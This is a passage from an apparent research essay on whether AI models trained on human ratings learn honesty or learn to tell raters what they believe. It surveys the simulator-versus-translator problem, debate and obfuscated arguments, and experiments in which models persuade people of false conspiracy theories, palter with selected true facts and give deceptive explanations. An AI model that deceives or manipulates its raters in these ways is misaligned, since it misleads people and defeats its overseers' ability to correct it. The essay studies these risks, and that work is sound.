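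More importantly for bias explanations, this theory treats an answer as only a value, such as "sunny", and the proof assumes that the answer doesn't influence the verdict, whereas an explanation is supposed to. If a model showed evaluators the sunshine records for other cold, dry days and they changed their minds, that mistake would disappear, and so would the incentive to copy it. The theorem would then apply to whatever learnable mistakes were left. But a deceptive explanation can influence the verdict too, and the theory doesn't cover that either.

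Two of the paper's other examples suggest when an explanation could remove a mistake. In the first, a drone measures its surroundings with a laser scanner, and its operator receives the same data as the model. The model can tell an obstacle's size and shape from the scans, but the operator sees an unintelligible cloud of points, and more points wouldn't help. The second example is the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that the planet existed and calculated where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position.

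A model may be able to correct an error that it can't explain, if its knowledge leads to something the rater can observe. A sceptic could have looked through Galle's telescope without understanding any of the calculation, and the drone's operator could walk over and measure the obstacle. But people in the diamond example rate a plan before the AI carries it out, so they have nothing to inspect, and the plans that matter most are those whose effects they would never see.

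### What perfect feedback would leave open

The paper's main theorem assumes feedback with no mistakes. Suppose the evaluator is right about everything that comes up in training but would be wrong in some situation that doesn't. A model that says what is true and a simulator, which says what the evaluator believes, then get exactly the same reward throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the simulator if the method doesn't favor one perfectly scoring model over another. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and never gets one wrong. When the model later meets a bug too subtle for the engineer, it might report the bug or say what the engineer would have said.

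Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. So even if explanations corrected every error raters made during training, the ratings alone couldn't guarantee that the model would be honest afterwards.

The theorem rules out only certainty that training will produce an honest model. It gives no probability, and would hold even if training produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000. It also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods have tendencies of their own, and the theorem wouldn't apply if these favoured honest models over simulators. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model and reward it for reporting what is there. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to provide feedback, but they don't offer a solution.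 They also assume that the model and the developers share the same concepts, so an ontology mismatch would be a further difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues had already looked for ways to make training produce the translator rather than the simulator when both reporters give the same answers. One idea is to penalise complexity, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning and a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But if the predictor is large enough, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning. Penalising computing time might work better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's computations, while the simulator has to reason through the footage again. That advantage could also disappear if the predictor is enormous and imitating human reasoning takes comparatively little computation.

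Developers could also penalise reporters that wait for the camera footage, because the simulator needs to know what the camera will show, while an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues reply with an example in which a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible can then say "safe" straight away.

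Developers could also compare answers across similar situations. A reporter that mentions tampering only when a person could see it would leave a suspicious pattern. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across many cases, which might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues couldn't show that it would always take more, but they thought such checks might give honesty a real advantage. At the time, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The 2026 theorem doesn't settle that question, because all of these methods are meant to make training less indifferent between honest reporters and simulators.

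### Lying and refuting a lie

A rater may not need to understand all of a model's reasoning if an opponent can show them the one place where it goes wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a training method based on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar must defend every part of a false story, while the opponent can choose which part to attack.

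The mathematical support comes from the theory of computation. A complete argument for an answer can branch into more steps than anyone could read, but a debate follows only one branch, as the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to decide. A judge with limited time who reads a single proof can reliably settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

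Irving and his co-authors also tried a very simple version of debate in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't make them up, so lying was harder than it would be in words. Experiments are needed to test whether people judge well enough for the claim to hold in ordinary argument.

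Debate should help with the false accusation of wishful thinking in the medical example. An opponent can ask how many healthy people test positive, and a debater defending the 90% answer has no good reply. But debate wouldn't by itself solve the problem of how much work an explanation can take. Christiano and colleagues include debate among the methods that might help people do science faster, and argue that even if it worked as intended, some of the model's knowledge could still take too much work to turn into arguments that people can follow.

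### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a different failure, the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in *Debate update* (2020), which came out of experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater makes a long argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which must be wrong because the conclusion is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the wrong step, and the dishonest debater may not know where it is either.

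The judge can't solve this problem with a simple rule. If an argument stands until someone finds its flaw, the dishonest debater wins, but if a debater can defeat a long argument by insisting that it must contain a flaw somewhere, sound arguments lose too. Suppose exactly one of an argument's 100 steps is wrong and the honest debater can't tell which. The honest debater then has to admit that any particular step the judge asks about is 99% likely to be right.

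For example, quick tests can show that a 600-digit number is the product of smaller numbers without revealing what those numbers are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and splits the claim in two: there are none in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false, but finding out which could take more computing power than anyone has. The dishonest debater can split each half again, and the honest debater will have the same problem.

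In this case the honest debater could teach the judge the quick test. A model that learned from data to recognise that a conclusion is false may not be able to do that. It knows enough to reject the obfuscated argument's conclusion but has nothing it can point to as evidence. Its explanation of the rater's bias would have to be something like "this long argument seems convincing, but I can tell that it is wrong", and a dishonest model could say that about any sound argument.

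Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find a flaw. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

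In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps were independent, the chance of all 100 being right would be only about 37%, far too low to establish the conclusion. The prover would then have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do because it can't locate the flaw either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that under certain conditions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. In the earlier forms of debate, it might have needed vastly more.

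The main condition is that the honest argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates of its steps barely change the conclusion. Suppose all 100 steps are certain, and a dishonest estimator puts each at 99%. The conclusion again falls to 37%, but the prover can complain only that each estimate is one percentage point too low. A five-step argument would still come out at 95%. A long argument would also be stable if it needed only 60 of its 100 steps to hold. The explanation of the medical test is stable because it is short, and a historical case might be stable because it rests on many separate documents. A long proof whose steps all depend on one another may be unstable.

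The guarantee is also about strategies available to the debaters, which training would still have to find. And somebody has to judge the smallest claims correctly. Cotra's medieval examiners, who trusted scripture over astronomy, could misjudge these claims however well the debate had gone until then.

### Is judging easier than producing?

All these schemes rely to some degree on people being better at recognising good work than at producing it. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, defends this idea in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says a person reviewing a large program written by a model will probably miss subtle bugs, but if another model points to a possible bug, the person can much more easily decide whether it is one. This argument is very similar to the one for explaining raters' biases to them.

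Leike argued in 2022 that researchers needn't solve alignment completely if they could build an AI that was safe enough to help with the research. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that selecting proposals because they look promising to reviewers also selects proposals that fool reviewers. When this is the main problem, he argued, "evaluation is not actually easier than generation". Christiano replied that people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but that the difference is small in some other fields. He placed alignment research in between. Wentworth answered that judging work is easy in the first three fields because they have precise concepts to judge by, which alignment research still lacks. Christiano thought that good concepts are also easier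 to recognise than to invent.

Wentworth's best argument was that good ten-page proposals should be exponentially rarer than ones a reviewer would accept as good, because they have to meet a further, complicated requirement. Another participant illustrated this with 2^200 proposals that look promising, of which 2^100 are correct. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then have about one chance in 10^30 of being correct.

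Christiano pointed out that the same counting argument applies to human authors, since most of the persuasive documents they could write would also be bad. Its conclusion is also the same however skilled the reviewer is, which he took as a sign that it leaves out what matters. Wentworth replied that human authors can observe how they reached a conclusion and needn't rely on the finished document. People can sometimes show that process to others, and it is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI that thinks very differently might find it easier to invent a process that people would accept than to follow one. Christiano thought it obviously wrong that better judgement would make no difference until it was almost perfect, and Wentworth accepted that this was the crux of their disagreement.

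Leike's position was more cautious than his slogan. He agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-generated proposals from ones that only look good. He also doubted that people without help could reject every bad proposal, although he thought it might not matter if they rejected some good ones, since an AI could produce more. He placed his hopes in AI assistance, which he thought could help people find flaws they would otherwise miss.

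Wentworth's count doesn't reliably indicate how often training would produce a bad proposal, because training doesn't pick documents at random. But it shows that Leike's example covers only part of the problem. A reviewer who can check a bug that somebody has found must still judge whether any serious bugs remain before approving the program. Another participant made a similar point about AES, a widely used encryption standard. By a rough guess, most of the work behind it went into learning what attacks a cipher must resist, designing the cipher took perhaps a tenth as much effort, and even now nobody can prove that it is secure.

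Christiano also thought that in a short evaluation it is obviously easier to fool people than to do good work, but that the balance shifts quickly when reviewers have plenty of time and well-informed critics to point out flaws. A rater choosing between two answers usually has only minutes, so even on the more optimistic view, the result depends on whether critics can show the rater a flaw small enough to check in that time.

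## Experiments on telling people they are wrong

Raters may not change their vote even when they can check a flaw in minutes, because people can understand an argument without being persuaded by it. Psychologists studied this long before language models were trained on ratings. In a typical experiment, people state a belief or make an estimate, learn why it may be wrong, and answer again.

### Naming a bias and teaching a method

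People see biases in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency that Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In their surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how bias could have produced such ratings, and most insisted that their own ratings were accurate. A rater who reads that "many people expect about 90" can react the same way, accepting that other people make this error but not that they made it themselves.

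Warnings about a specific bias also have a poor record. *Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned some participants about it in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), but the irrelevant number still influenced their estimates. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found a partial exception in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005). A warning helped people who had started from a number of their own and adjusted it too little, but not people given a number by the experimenter. The first group probably knew which way to adjust and only had to go further.

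Giving people something specific to do works better. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed studies of the death penalty to students who strongly supported or opposed it. Asking some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference, and they still thought better of the studies that agreed with them. The researchers asked others to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been the opposite, and this removed the bias. Similarly, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found that an arbitrary price had less influence on car experts' valuations after the experts had thought of reasons why it might be wrong.

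The method can backfire if it is too demanding. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), studied hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was always likely. People who had to list ten ways events could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found it so hard to think of ten.

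Training with feedback can have lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either watch an instructional video or play a computer game that gave them practice and showed them their own biased answers. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% at both times. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested a single training session outside the laboratory. Some of their 290 graduate students took the session before an ordinary business case and others after it, and nobody mentioned a connection between the two. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the worse solution, which confirmed the case's initial hypothesis. However, who trained first depended on the students'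 timetables, so this was weaker evidence than a fully randomised experiment.

We know much less about whether such training carries over to other kinds of problem. Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet reviewed the evidence in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021). They found only about a dozen suitable studies, few of which tested transfer, and concluded that there was too little evidence to show that the training substantially improves real-life decisions. A short lesson on false alarms might therefore help raters with medical tests without making them better at judging economic arguments.

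These studies suggest that naming an error does little by itself. In the medical example, most of the benefit would have to come from the instruction to picture 1,000 people and count.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory is a harder test than an estimate, because people hold it for longer and may care about it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model for three rounds. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers had given the model the participants' reasons and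 instructed it to persuade them that the theory was false. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else. The difference was 12.3 points in the second. Belief had not rebounded significantly ten days or two months after the first experiment. It fell even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though only by about 6 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to *EXPERT REACTION*, a briefing from the science news service Scimex.

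The researchers corrected their public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The corrected summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months.

This result is encouraging for the idea of explaining raters' biases to them, because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories met emotional needs and that facts would therefore not change believers' minds. But the conversations were mostly about the evidence for the theory, while explaining a rater's bias also involves telling raters something about themselves. The participants had also given their reasons beforehand, which raters don't normally do.

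### Which part of the conversation works

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) summarises follow-up experiments that varied the model's instructions and how researchers presented the conversation. Relevant facts and evidence mattered most in making the arguments effective. The arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on a special trust in machines.

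Their own experiments tested the method when few facts were available. They recruited 472 people 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All held some conspiratorial belief about the event. One group discussed the belief with a model, another read a list of the known facts, and a third discussed an unrelated topic with a model. Compared with the unrelated conversation, discussing the belief reduced it by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second.

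The list of facts was much less effective than the conversation, which reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more. The list therefore reduced belief by only about 1 point more than talking about something irrelevant. Facts may be what makes a conversation work, but people seem to need help connecting them to their own reasons for the belief. This matters for the simplest form of the proposal, in which the explanation is a fixed paragraph inside an answer and the rater can't reply.

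Little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, and the model also used fewer facts and logical arguments than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked people what would change their minds, and pointed them to credible sources. These tactics resemble the methods that worked in the older psychology experiments. But the model chose the tactics and the researchers only counted them afterwards, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's beliefs.

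The researchers also checked whether people became less inclined to believe new conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. People who had discussed the first attempt with the model were less likely to think that the truth about the gunman would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers ran a similar test using an attack on a church in Michigan. They found no significant effect on beliefs about the attack, although general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower. So the evidence that people learned a general lesson is weak here too.

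### The same method in the false direction

Most of the theories in these experiments were false, so the model was usually arguing for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the same method but randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the model to lie. In the third, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

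| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, arguing for the truth did not shift beliefs detectably more, on average, than arguing for the theory. But it did produce more large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it. People assigned to that version believed the theory 14 points less afterward.

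Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its ability to refute them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. The model selected suggestive facts, left out their context, and placed them side by side so that they seemed to support a false conclusion. Researchers call this *paltering*. The deceptive answer about the medical test uses its true first sentence the same way. A developer who checked every sentence of an explanation for accuracy would catch invented evidence but could easily miss paltering.

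The advantage for truth in the third experiment came from an instruction to the model, as people weren't any better at recognising bad arguments. But in the proposal, the raters' judgement is supposed to reward honesty. A model that followed a rule of accuracy strictly enough would already have much of the honesty that the ratings were meant to teach it.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) distinguishes symmetric persuasion techniques, which work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, from asymmetric ones, which work much better for truths. Deductive reasoning is supposed to be asymmetric, because a valid argument from true premises can't reach a false conclusion. A confident tone is presumably symmetric. The proposal requires bias explanations to be asymmetric when used by a model that would gain from misusing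 them.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations directly in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. The experiment had 589 participants, and the analysis of news headlines covers 11,780 ratings. Participants rated how true each headline was from 1 to 5, saw AI feedback and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a "true" or "false" label, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model. Both the labels and the explanations were sometimes deceptive.

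A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered it in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones.

That last comparison is alarming, but it deserves some caution. The researchers hadn't planned it. They had also selected explanations for relevance and quality, and they measured beliefs only immediately afterwards. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point but down by 3, so deceptive feedback may have had more room to change ratings. The results show that a false explanation can add to the effect of a false label, but they are weaker evidence that false explanations are inherently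 more persuasive.

The experiment did find one sign of asymmetry. Explanations that didn't logically support their conclusion were less effective at making people believe false headlines. Readers can notice a gap in an argument without looking anything up, but a valid argument can still start from a false premise. Bad logic also made no significant difference when the explanation was meant to discredit a true headline. People who did better on a test of careful thinking weren't significantly harder to deceive. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

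Questions with clear answers and money at stake might favour the truth more. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some of the 888 quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to push for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

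| Persuader | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The difference in the table doesn't by itself show that truth is more persuasive, because people get many quiz questions right without help. If 71.5% would have chosen the right answer on their own, Claude would have added about 17 points to the share choosing whichever answer it argued for, right or wrong, and the whole difference would have come from what people already knew. If fewer than 71.5% would have been right on their own, truthful persuasion had the larger effect, and if more, deceptive persuasion did.

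Claude also beat the humans by more when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points), perhaps because the humans had left little room for improvement on the right ones. A persuader can therefore get better at arguing for both right and wrong answers while the advantage of arguing for right ones shrinks.

### Persuasion by volume

Larger experiments suggest why people don't distinguish true arguments from false ones more reliably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 British political issues in experiments involving 76,977 people. They used a model to check 466,769 of the factual claims made in these conversations, after comparing its judgements with those of professional fact-checkers. The more factual claims a model made, the more it changed opinions. Telling a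 model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive.

But the same instruction made some models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other strategies. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, and sent the reply with the highest prediction. This is similar to using a reward model, except that the score was based on changed opinions. This method made the smaller group of open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

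The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. On this evidence, a model with enough true claims to make would not become more persuasive by lying. However, it would not become less persuasive either, and it may run out of relevant true claims while it can still make false ones.

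That could be a problem for short explanations. The case for 9% rests on one count, while a model arguing for 90% could add patient stories, statistics about missed diagnoses and descriptions of the laboratory. It is uncertain whether the extra material would help on a question with a definite answer, because these experiments measured political opinions, and most political positions have some true facts in their favour.

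*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The study collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited a model to about the length and speed of human messages, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model's advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

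People could barely detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A rater who rewards answers for being informative could therefore reward false claims as readily as true ones.

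The effects on political opinions faded faster than those on conspiracy beliefs. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the 2025 experiments, and in the 2026 experiments it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading matters for lessons given to raters in advance, because their effects have to last as long as the raters work. It is largely irrelevant to an explanation inside an answer, since the rater votes minutes after reading it and the vote stays in the training data even if the rater later changes their mind.

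### When the choice stays with the person

The proposal leaves the decision to the rater. Participants in all of these experiments were also formally free to decide, since they could ignore the AI, argue with it or leave their answer alone. We can apply a stricter test of free choice, such as whether the person would have reached the same conclusion if the model had argued for the opposite one.

By that test, many participants in the conspiracy experiments didn't decide very much. In the first experiment with models arguing both ways, average belief started at about 55 out of 100. It rose to about 69 when the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for the conspiracy theory, and fell to about 43 when they assigned it to argue against. Participants had no idea that the assignment affected them so much, and they rated the model arguing for the theory as about as unbiased as the one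 arguing against it.

A test this strict would rule out some ordinary teaching, because students also tend to believe whatever a good teacher tells them. An explanation can influence someone heavily and still respect their judgement if it gives them a way to find out if it is wrong, as the count in the medical example does, unlike the false charge of wishful thinking. An explanation can be manipulative in this sense even if every statement in it is true, as in paltering, and even if its conclusion is true. For example, a model could get a rater to accept the correct 9% answer without judging it, by giving them 37 claims they had no time to check.

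So the conditions of the conversation matter as much as the formal freedom to disagree. The rater needs enough time to check the claims, few enough claims to check, and some access to the other side's evidence. Seeing the model make mistakes may also help. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people finding out that it was unreliable. But a rater who then trusts every explanation less will also reject more of the true ones.

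### From a changed belief to a vote

Belief experiments usually report an average change, whereas the reward depends on how many raters choose each answer. In the first experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, belief fell by about a fifth, but only 27.4% of people ended up below the midpoint of the scale, doubting the theory more than they believed it. If an explanation of the medical test changed the votes of the same proportion of mistaken raters, the honest answer would gain about 22 of the 80 votes against it, and its share would rise from 20% to 42%. Even then, the model in the earlier calculation, which was honest 90% of the time before training, would give deceptive answers about 74% of the time afterwards.

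That may be too pessimistic, since a first guess about a medical test should be easier to give up than a conspiracy theory someone has believed for years. It is also optimistic in one respect, because nobody was arguing for the conspiracy theory at the same time.

A person's opinion of the AI can also change independently of their belief. In the first two experiments where the AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory, people rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and found it more informative and collaborative when it took that side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against one was challenging their judgement. Honestly explaining a rater's bias also challenges their judgement. If raters score an answer partly by how helpful or pleasant it seems, they might accept the correction and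 still give the answer a lower score.

The fourth experiment found that the truth had an advantage in what people were willing to post. People wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People's beliefs had moved about equally in both directions, so they seem to have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. A rater might take similar care over a vote if they expected someone to check it, but these experiments didn't ask anyone to choose between answers.

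A rater comparing two explained answers also sees the case for both sides, whereas participants in these experiments usually heard only one. The conspiracy experiments came closest to the rater's situation. At the end, people who had heard the case for a theory had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers had told them that the first conversation was misleading, whereas a rater has to work out which of the two explanations is the correction.

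## Experiments on raters helped by critiques, debates and explanations

Some experiments come closer to the rater's situation because participants choose between answers and can see arguments for both. Participants typically choose once, get help from an AI model, and choose again. The researchers compare each choice with a gold label, the answer they treat as correct, to count how many choices changed from wrong to right after the help and how many changed from right to wrong.

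### Raters who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger planes had never existed was asked whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only paid for exploratory research.

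Some participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for a different statement. Others took part in a *consultancy*, the usual comparison for debate, in which a single copy argued for one statement, whether it was right or wrong, and answered the participant's questions.

| Help | General belief at the start | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
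| Debate | True | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | Everyone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | Everyone | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the overall improvement with debate was statistically significant. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, which could easily be chance with 92 people in one and 80 in the other. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

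Of the 54 people who chose the wrong statement before the debate, 19 switched to the right one, but about two-thirds stayed wrong. Of the 38 who had been right, 4 switched to the wrong one. If raters switched at the same rates in the medical example, where 80 of 100 start out wrong, the honest answer's share would rise from 20% to about 46%. That is still a minority, and the model from the earlier calculations, which started out 90% honest, would give deceptive answers about 35% of the time after training. This is only a rough guide to how much a good debate might correct raters, because the count of healthy people may well be more convincing than a debate about aviation policy.

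Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of people who had read the same debate. Combining votes in groups of three, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another produced no further gain. There was little evidence that people learned anything general from the debate. When they answered a question about a different aspect of the topic afterward, 58.4% got it right, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

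In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs that people were more likely to care about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o used reference sources to supply the arguments, and the judges could question it. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

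| Help | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, and their final accuracy was 15.2 points lower than with debate. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and wasn't significant.

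These results are encouraging, but the sceptics are a poor stand-in for raters with a systematic error. They began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, partly because a mainstream outlook isn't enough to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Confidence is a better sign of an entrenched mistake, and the proposal most needs to correct errors that raters hold confidently. Among judges who started out wrong, debate changed the minds of 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence, and only 33.3% with high confidence.

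Neither experiment included a group that answered twice without help, so some of the switches may have been second thoughts or fresh guesses.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check sentences that Gemini models had written in reply to users. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict. Its verdict was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for a person working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

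The researchers concentrated on those 280 sentences and split a new round of raters into ten groups. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. Accuracy improved significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%, only when raters saw the search results and selected quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
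|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Full arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts benefited most when the assistant was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong, which researchers call *over-reliance*. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing opposing arguments, a very short form of debate, prevented over-reliance but didn't make raters more accurate. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored much of the text, because it was twice as long as the next longest kind of help and the team hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

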